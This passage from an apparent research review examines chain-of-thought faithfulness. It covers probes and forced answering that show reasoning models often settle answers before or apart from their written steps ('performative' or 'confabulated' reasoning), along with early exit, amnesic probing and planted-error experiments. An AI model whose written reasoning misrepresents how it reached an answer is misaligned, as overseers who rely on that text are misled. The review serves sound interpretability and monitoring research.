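R1 fits a clean split between easy and hard questions, but GPT-OSS's rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones. Some of this may be measurement error. GPT-OSS writes fewer steps, which makes its accuracy curves noisier, and Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them before computing the slopes. They also trained the probes only on MMLU, and GPT-OSS's probe transferred poorly to GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 67.8% for R1's. But poor transfer cannot explain the rate of 0.185 for forced answering. GPT-OSS may recall the answers to some of the hard questions and work out the others, which would give an average in between.

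The rate has two weaknesses as a measure of performative reasoning. It compares slopes, so it would be zero for a gap that stayed constant throughout the text. R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond were already partly readable at the outset. At least one of the two methods, the probe or forced answering, matched the eventual choice about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses. The monitor's instructions also favored "N/A" over an early guess, which widens the gap at the start. The rate therefore measures how late the text discloses the answer, without testing whether the model needed the text.

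### Model size

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen 2.5 models on R1's output. The probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1. In the smallest model, the answer was barely readable at first and emerged mostly in the second half of the text.

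A larger model has probably memorized more facts, so it can recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out. If so, how early the answer becomes readable depends on how hard the question is for the particular model. But R1 also differs from the smaller models in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also worked at some layers and failed at others, possibly because their training was unstable.

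### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "aha" and change course. R1 and GPT-OSS did this about half as often when the answer was already settled, which suggests that it isn't only a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step at which a text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. These responses contained 2.0 changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

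Changes of course are thus about twice as common when the model is less confident. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. That is hard to reconcile with the confident responses, where they are still about half as common as in the others.

The results for single steps are inconsistent. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the probe's leading option changed by 20 percentage points between two steps, then checked the next ten steps for reconsiderations. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as frequent after such a shift as elsewhere, which suggests that the written reconsideration reflected a change that had already happened. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS it varied between the two question sets. It also depended on how many steps were checked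 and how large a shift had to be to count.

The pattern can vary a lot between responses. When R1 answered a question about the output of some Python 3 code, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the text at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, while the text covered all four options three times.

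### Agreement between the text and the internal answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared text and activations step by step in nine models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output stage to activations from inside the network to get probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. On average, the two measures agreed, with both true or both false, at 61.9% of steps.

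Agreement varied more between tasks than between models. It was between 70% and 81% for every model on GPQA-Diamond, but between 4% and 37% on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about finding a path through a network. ProsQA does not fit the idea that reasoning on hard questions is genuine, because the models got almost none of its puzzles right without written reasoning and over 94% with it.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to text that continues after the model has committed to an answer. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal probability hardly changed from one step to the next. They call these "confabulated steps", which does not mean the text is false. But the probability can also stay flat because it is still low. Text that mentions the correct option before the model has committed to it also counts as a mismatch, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the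 answer tended to appear in the text first. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the internal commitment did not precede the text by two steps or more.

Other evidence supports their interpretation for at least some of these steps. In a subset of 314 responses, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85 at the confabulated steps, and the leading answer never changed during them. Replacing such a step with text from another response lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for other steps.

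The study also compared Qwen 2.5 models with the versions that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. This training lowered agreement by 0.5 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, raised it by 5.6 points at 14 billion and lowered it by 10.6 points at 32 billion. The apparent reversal between the two larger sizes depends on one task at each size. Without MMLU-Pro, the drop at 32 billion shrinks to 1.2 points, and without a task about tracking shuffled objects, the gain at 14 billion disappears. The difference between the smallest and largest models is not statistically significant.

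The kind of mismatch changed more clearly. At 32 billion parameters, training reduced the share of confabulated steps from 57.6% to 37.4%, while confident disagreements between activations and text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

### A sharp commitment boundary

The averages in these studies could hide sudden changes in individual responses. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by forcing an answer after every sentence and recording the model's confidence in it. They kept only responses where the model had been wrong without reasoning and where reasoning had substantially raised its confidence. The model could not reach these answers silently from the question alone, so something during the writing must have made the difference.

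Confidence usually rose in one large jump rather than gradually. For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. The forced answer remained stable after this boundary. Before it, the models sometimes settled on other answers and then dropped them, and responses where this happened were more than twice as long as those where it didn't.

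The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the text for Google's Gemma 4 26B, depending on the question set, and 43% to 68% through for GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than question difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. But Scalena and colleagues kept only questions that the models got wrong without reasoning, which excluded the easy questions on which performative reasoning is most common.

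They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers removed all the later text when they altered numbers before the boundary, but left the earlier text intact when they altered numbers after it. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary still changed more than a quarter of the answers, although Scalena and colleagues describe the sentences there as "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. As with the misleading arguments of Cox and colleagues, text that the model does not need can still mislead it.

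*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in nearly all the models it tested, the average probability of the final answer kept rising as more of the reasoning became available, and interprets this as a sign that the models were using their reasoning. The probability could still jump suddenly within each response. If the jumps come at different points in different responses, the average will rise smoothly, and it will keep rising to the end as long as some jumps come late.

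### Answers that appear only at the last step

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found tasks where the answer can't be read from the model's activations until the reasoning is almost complete. They trained probes to predict the final answer from one token's activations at a time, on 12 tasks, in Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

In the parity task, the model has to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. After Qwen3-32B had counted the next-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.51 to 0.97.

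The structure of the task explains this result, because any remaining digit can change the answer from even to odd, so a partial count doesn't help predict it. A model could have the answer early only if it had silently counted the whole sequence, but both models did little better than guessing without written steps.

On MMLU and everyday-knowledge questions, the probes did find an early signal, but the answers they predicted were correct less often than the model's own answers when it had to respond immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contain a rough impression of the answer but no precise plan. This gap in accuracy could also come from the limits of a single-token probe, as in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

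### Stopping the reasoning early

Stopping the reasoning early, a technique called early exit, should not reduce accuracy if the answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues stopped each response once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire reports the results, with accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy with full reasoning.

| Questions | Tokens saved, R1 | Tokens saved, GPT-OSS | Accuracy kept, R1 | Accuracy kept, GPT-OSS |
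|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 to detect the commitment boundary, then used it to stop R1's reasoning early on other tasks. This saved 35% of tokens on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond and 25% on AIME 2025. On a set of logic puzzles it saved only 6%, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

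Xu and colleagues used the first five tokens of the reasoning to decide whether the model needed to reason. This let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on 16.2% of everyday-knowledge questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, but on no parity questions. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

Finding the right stopping point is much easier afterwards than while the model is writing. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and looked for the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. Half of the responses reached this point within the first 36% of their reasoning. The tokens after it made up 54% of all reasoning tokens on hard problems and 64% on a broader set of questions. *Settle* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MATH-500, where 84% to 88% of responses reached a correct answer that no longer changed,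 typically 19% to 32% of the way through.

But Lorup identified these points by looking at the complete response, and an answer that turned out to be final may still have been open to revision when it first appeared. Stopping the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed reduced its accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, so some answers that looked settled would have changed from wrong to right.

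Lorup also trained the model on its own shortest correct responses. The new version used a third fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy, and 86% of the reasoning tokens it saved came from after the answer had stopped changing. With a much higher length limit, however, it solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original, so training a model to write less can make it fail on some problems that need long reasoning.

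### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A model can recall the answers to many MMLU questions without writing anything, but it has to compute the answer to a parity question. Parts of a calculation can also be readable long before the result. Dalton (2026) trained probes to detect the carries in addition problems in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The probes worked slightly better at the end of the prompt than two thirds of the way through the written reasoning. Each carry depends only on digits in the question, so the model can compute it without writing anything first.

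Models also differ in how much they write once they have an answer. All the boundary positions are fractions of the whole text, so a model that checks its work at length will appear to commit earlier than one that doesn't, even if both needed the same number of sentences to find the answer. This might explain some of the difference between Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B.

The methods of reading differ too. A probe on single tokens can miss an answer that an attention probe finds. On the same responses, the first reached 31.9% and the second 88.0%. Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's own choice, whereas Li and colleagues tracked the correct answer, which the model may never give. Forced answering can also produce an answer that did not exist before the interruption. A probe in the middle of the text may be detecting an answer that the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability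 Is Not a Decision* examines this possibility.

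## Does a readable answer mean the model has decided?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain something that predicts the answer. It doesn't show what that something is or whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the probe and the model are disconnected, so a probe can rely on information that the model ignores.

Suppose a probe predicts 647 partway through the reasoning on 204 + 443. It may have found any of four things:

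- *A settled decision.* The model has fixed on 647, and this internal state will produce the final answer.
- *A revisable leaning.* The model favors 647 for now, but further reasoning could change that.
- *Features of the question.* The activations contain facts that happen to predict the answer, such as the size and last digit of each number, although the model hasn't yet added them.
- *The next word.* The model is about to write "647" as a step in its reasoning, so its activations have to contain the number whether or not it has chosen an answer.

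### Separating the final answer from the next word

A chain of thought often names several candidates before it settles on one. If the next candidate is also the final answer, a probe for the answer will succeed even if the model has not chosen yet. To test for this, Han, Kim and Jeon trained the same kind of probe on both the next candidate and the final answer in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They looked at places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate, so that the two targets differed.

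The paper's main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which a model applies rules to pick one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers kept only responses that ended correctly. From each response, they took the activations at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the text had not yet named the right one.

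The probe compares these activations with the model's own representation of each candidate and picks the best match. One copy learned to predict *M*, the candidate that the model names next, and another learned to predict *F*, the final answer. If *K* is the number of candidates in a puzzle, then

emission gap = [accuracy on *M* − average of 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy on *F* − average of 1/*K*].

The subtracted terms are nulls, the scores a probe could reach without detecting its target. For the final answer, the null is 1/*K*, the chance of guessing one candidate out of *K*. The null for the next candidate is stricter, 1/(*K* − 1), because that candidate is always wrong in this sample, and a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would be guessing among the remaining *K* − 1.

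| Model | Next candidate (null) | Final answer (null) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |

In both models, the probe usually identified the next candidate but did little better than chance on the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this pattern held from layer 20 through the last layer, 32. A gap at the last layer alone would be unsurprising, because that layer has to produce the next token.

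The final answer became readable when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named the answer in its conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, about chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who had probed only for the final answer could have mistaken this rise for the moment the model decided.

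The low scores on the final answer could also mean that the probe wasn't sensitive enough to detect it. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's representation to Qwen3.5-4B's activations, then trained the probe again. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the signal at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 with no planted signal. The probe would therefore have detected even a fairly weak signal of this form. The model could still represent its answer more weakly or in some other form.

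### A case where the final answer is the stronger signal

The order reversed when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode switched on. Han and colleagues set the rules of this test before generating the data. They used an attention probe on all the text so far, as Boppana and colleagues had done. Here *M* was the first option letter in the next 64 tokens, and *F* was the model's final choice, right or wrong. The test covered every point in the reasoning where *M* and *F* differed, across 467 questions.

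The researchers compared each probe with a baseline that always guesses the most common letter. At layer 22, accuracy exceeded the baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next letter. At layer 31, the figures were 0.576 and 0.173.

Later checks on the same data suggest that the probe had found the model's own choice. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%. The probe already beat the baseline by 0.402 before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only 0.175.

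The two targets differ in difficulty, though, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. The difference in accuracy therefore does not measure how much information the activations hold about each.

Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the order, because the two experiments differ in model, task, probe, reasoning mode and the points tested. They tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running two models on both tasks with one method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably in either model, so they could not make the comparison. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also gave the stronger signal for the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19. They treat this result as exploratory because some of the probes used for it had failed an earlier training check.

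If that result holds, Qwen3.5-4B has produced both orders, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks may matter more. A model can recall many MMLU answers, but it has to work out a DecisionDepth puzzle, and Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than chance when it had to answer these puzzles immediately. If the model has no early answer, a probe can find only the next candidate. This explanation would fit the contrast Xu and colleagues found between everyday knowledge and parity, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

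### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. A control task replaces the real labels with random but consistent ones. In an experiment on parts of speech, each word kept one random label wherever it appeared, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising the words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

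A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 97.3% is weaker evidence about the activations because the network could have memorised much of the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that random labels create an unnatural task that a pure memoriser solves best.

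A probe trained on chains of thought might rely on a token's position instead of its word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations from a chain of thought will recover the answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers trained probes on the real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC exceeded that of the control probes by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B.

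Control tasks do not rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting a feature correlated with the answer instead of the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that when activations contain a feature correlated with a concept, a probe can appear to find the concept even if it is absent. The probe's accuracy increases with the strength of the correlation.

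One way to look for such features is to predict the answer from the text alone. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, only slightly better than a text-only classifier at 0.631. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. In a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 from text alone. Features of the conversation could explain most of the early signal in the reasoning model, but not in the version that decides directly. Mendi and Bent also warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may only recover what the model has just written.

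In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, but predicted whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. After the first step, a probe on Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of 0.787, while a classifier based on word frequencies had 0.590. A better text classifier might narrow that gap. The probe might also have been detecting hard problems, so they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe gave wrong attempts higher scores on average in four ordinary models, although the difference was small in one. A reasoning model showed no such effect, but only 14 of its problems had both right and wrong attempts.

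For some questions, the distinction between a feature and an answer is unclear, as with the general judgement of implausibility that Cox and colleagues may have detected.

### Answers that a model gives and then drops

Researchers have to follow the answer over time to distinguish a leaning from a settled decision. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) made a model give an answer every 64 tokens during 1,500 responses to MATH-500 problems. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In 736 responses, it repeated an answer for a while and later abandoned it. The first answer to come up three times in a row was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the answers after full reasoning.

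Many of these early answers seem to result from forcing the model to answer. Mo and colleagues interrupted two models at the same points with two differently worded requests for an answer. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% of the time in the final third. If the models had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, the wording should have mattered less. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also reports that forced answers are unstable, changing briefly about three times per response on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

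Other temporary answers seem to be genuine hypotheses. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B tended to consider the same wrong answers in separate attempts at a problem, which would be unlikely if they were random placeholders. Their probe for the commitment boundary has to distinguish temporary answers from final ones, and on MATH-500 it signalled a final answer too early in 6% of GPT-OSS 20B's responses and 16% of Gemma 4 26B's. Activations may therefore contain some information about whether an answer will last, as well as which answer currently leads.

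Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, defined commitment without a probe, using the probabilities that the model itself gives to each answer:

*δ* = log P("yes" | text so far) − log P("no" | text so far).

A model commits at the first token where *δ* favors its eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, and does not switch to favoring the other answer before the answer appears. Qwen3-4B was asked to state, at the end of a five-line response, whether the sum of four numbers was even. On average, it committed about 26 tokens into the response and 17 tokens before its verdict. Because it had already written some text by then, the preference may not have formed silently. Commitment can also be identified only after the answer appears, and a preference that never switched might have switched if the text had been different.

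### Removing the answer from the activations

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this check. If a probe relies on a direction *w* of length 1, the edit is

new activations = old activations − (old activations · *w*) × *w*.

The result has no component along *w*. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the step until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since any large edit can damage a model.

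Removing information about detailed parts of speech from BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context, cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing random directions left it at 56.5%. But removing information about where phrases begin had no harmful effect, although a probe could detect that information with 85.1% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

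Repeated removal is imprecise. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Two newer methods passed this comparison with random removal. Mean projection removes the differences between class averages, and *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula to erase everything a linear probe could use. For grammatical relations, the newer methods removed 41 directions, while the original removed 779. For a yes-or-no answer, mean projection would remove one direction, the difference of means that Cox and colleagues used for steering.

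Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied tiny models trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could detect how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing that information barely affected performance. Blocking the models' attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking attention to a random token. Further tests suggested that the models used depth to work out where to attend, so removing information in one place can fail to show that a model uses it elsewhere.

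A model can also contain the right answer and fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model chose the wrong candidate, a probe on its last layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve reasoning, but steering raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and transplanting activations from correct attempts often made the output incoherent. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", although an edit that makes the output incoherent is a poor test of what the original signal did.

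Han and colleagues had similar trouble with interventions. In a trial run, their steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it. Then, at the position just before a candidate's name, they replaced all the activations at one layer with those from before another candidate's name. The model wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This exploratory test suggests that the signal for the next candidate can change a great deal with little effect on the final answer.

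### Which explanations the early-answer studies can exclude

Cox and colleagues probed activations before any reasoning, when the next words are the start of an explanation, so their signal probably does not come from the next word. Steering along the probe's direction changed many answers, which shows that the direction can affect the answer. But steering adds a signal that the model did not produce itself, and only removing the direction would test whether the model relied on it in ordinary runs. On anachronisms, misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers, which fits a leaning better than a settled decision.

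The MMLU evidence from Boppana and colleagues rules out more explanations. When forced to answer, even early in its reasoning, the model gave the answer it eventually chose, so it could already produce that answer and didn't just hold features that predict it. The results for Qwen3-8B also make the next word a less likely explanation, although that model is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. In many of R1's responses, the probe's confidence stayed high from start to finish. A settled decision would produce this pattern, but so would a leaning that nothing in the text challenged.

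Readability that rises late is harder to interpret. In Xu and colleagues' parity task, the answer became readable once the model had finished counting, but by then the model may also have been about to write the result.

Decodability alone could not establish overdetermination in any of these studies, even if the probe had found a settled decision. Overdetermination requires that the silent computation and the text each be enough to produce 647, and that both be at work in the original run. A decodable 647 might be an unused backup, or it might affect the output only by shaping the written partial sums. A 647 decoded partway through the reasoning may itself have come from those sums.

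## When do the written steps still change the answer?

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. On some questions, models give the same answer after almost any alteration, while on others one wrong number is enough to produce a wrong answer. Much of the difference comes from how hard the question is for the particular model.

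### Truncated reasoning and planted mistakes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran an early series of such tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight kinds of multiple-choice questions, writing an average of four sentences of reasoning before each answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there.

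In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model had multiplied the two figures to get the right answer, 7.2%. After the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Each task's score is its "area over the curve", which is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model gained from reasoning.

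| Task | Truncation | Planted mistakes | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
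| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Answers often depended on the written reasoning for algebra problems, but almost never for easy science questions. The gain in accuracy from reasoning was a poor predictor of this dependence. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA and reduced it on HellaSwag, yet the text changed a fair number of answers on both tasks.

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, changes became rarer as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. We would expect both trends if a model depends on its written reasoning mainly when it can't reach the answer silently. On most of the multiple-choice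 tasks, the smallest models didn't follow the trend with size, probably because they were too weak to benefit from reasoning at all.

### One altered step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied when an error in one step carries through to the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The altered step came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a false claim, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option was right.

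Suppose a step adds 5 apples and 3 apples to get 8, and the researchers change it to 5 + 7 = 12. The model can continue in three ways:

- *Bypass.* It gives 8 without mentioning the error.
- *Self-correction.* It points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and gives 8.
- *Error propagation.* It accepts the altered step and gives 12.

The table shows how often errors propagated, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets. DeepSeek trained the third model on R1's output.

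| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama each followed errors more often on the sets where they were less accurate. On all three sets, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors.

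Gemma's error propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. Two human annotators checked a random sample of 60 continuations and found error propagation in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found it in 15% of those from MMLU and in none from GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

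### Difficulty and the kind of error

The main experiment altered numbers only on GSM8K, the easiest set, so the kind of error could explain part of the difference. Jia and Mu therefore ran further tests on Gemma, inserting false claims into the reasoning on GSM8K and altering numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the errors propagated.

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
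|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The 6.5% and 64.5% that Jia and Mu contrast differ in both problem difficulty and the kind of error. For the same kind of error, harder problems raised propagation from 3.9% to 64.5% for changed numbers and from 6.5% to 18.6% for false claims. The kind of error also made a large difference on the hard problems. A wrong number is used directly in the next calculation, while a model can more easily disregard a false claim about the result. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it.

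In a regression over all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. This probably understates the effect of the kind of error, because the hardest level in the regression contained only changed numbers. The comparison within MMLU is cleaner because the question format and the kinds of false claim stayed the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it normally answered 93% of questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally answered 36% correctly.

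### Bypass and self-correction

Whether a continuation counts as bypass or self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one borderline case, the altered step gave "not(True)" as true, and the tested model then used the correct value without comment. It may have silently corrected the error, or it may never have used the altered step.

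Two human annotators independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on which ones had propagated the error. They classified most of the supposed self-corrections as bypass, because the model had not responded to the error at all. The published rates of self-correction, including 36.3% for Gemma on MMLU, are therefore probably much too high. The rates of error propagation do not depend on the distinction between self-correction and bypass.

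A bypass shows that the model could recover the right value without the altered step. It may still have needed the rest of the text, since it could use the question and the earlier steps and write new steps before answering. On school word problems, Gemma bypassed 94.5% of single altered steps, whereas GPT-3.5 answered almost none of the problems correctly when Bao and colleagues replaced all the numbers in its reasoning. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that intact steps can make up for an altered one.

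### Reasoning models and the intact thinking passage

The model trained on R1's output followed far fewer errors than Gemma or Llama on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training makes a model check its work. But they altered only the tidier solution the model writes after its long thinking passage. If that passage stayed in the context, the model could have taken the right value from it, so the low rates don't show that the model could answer without its text. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, an intact thinking passage did not prevent errors in DeepSeek-R1's addition, but a whole solution of random content is a much larger disturbance than one false step.

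Jia and Mu also tested whether they could control how Gemma responded to an error. A probe on activations around the altered step predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the error would propagate. But steering along a single direction from such a probe had no more effect than steering along a random one. Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the error had propagated.

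### Answers that form as the model writes

If a model relies on its written steps to solve hard problems, probes should find the answer only after it starts writing. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using small chains of equations. In a typical problem, the model reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and writes that B is 5, then that A is 1 + 5, then that A is 6. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models solved nearly all of these.

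The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer. The table shows the best probe's accuracy for Qwen 2.5 7B before and after the model began to write.

| Value to predict | Calculations needed | Before writing | During writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2" | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2" | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
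| A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2" | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

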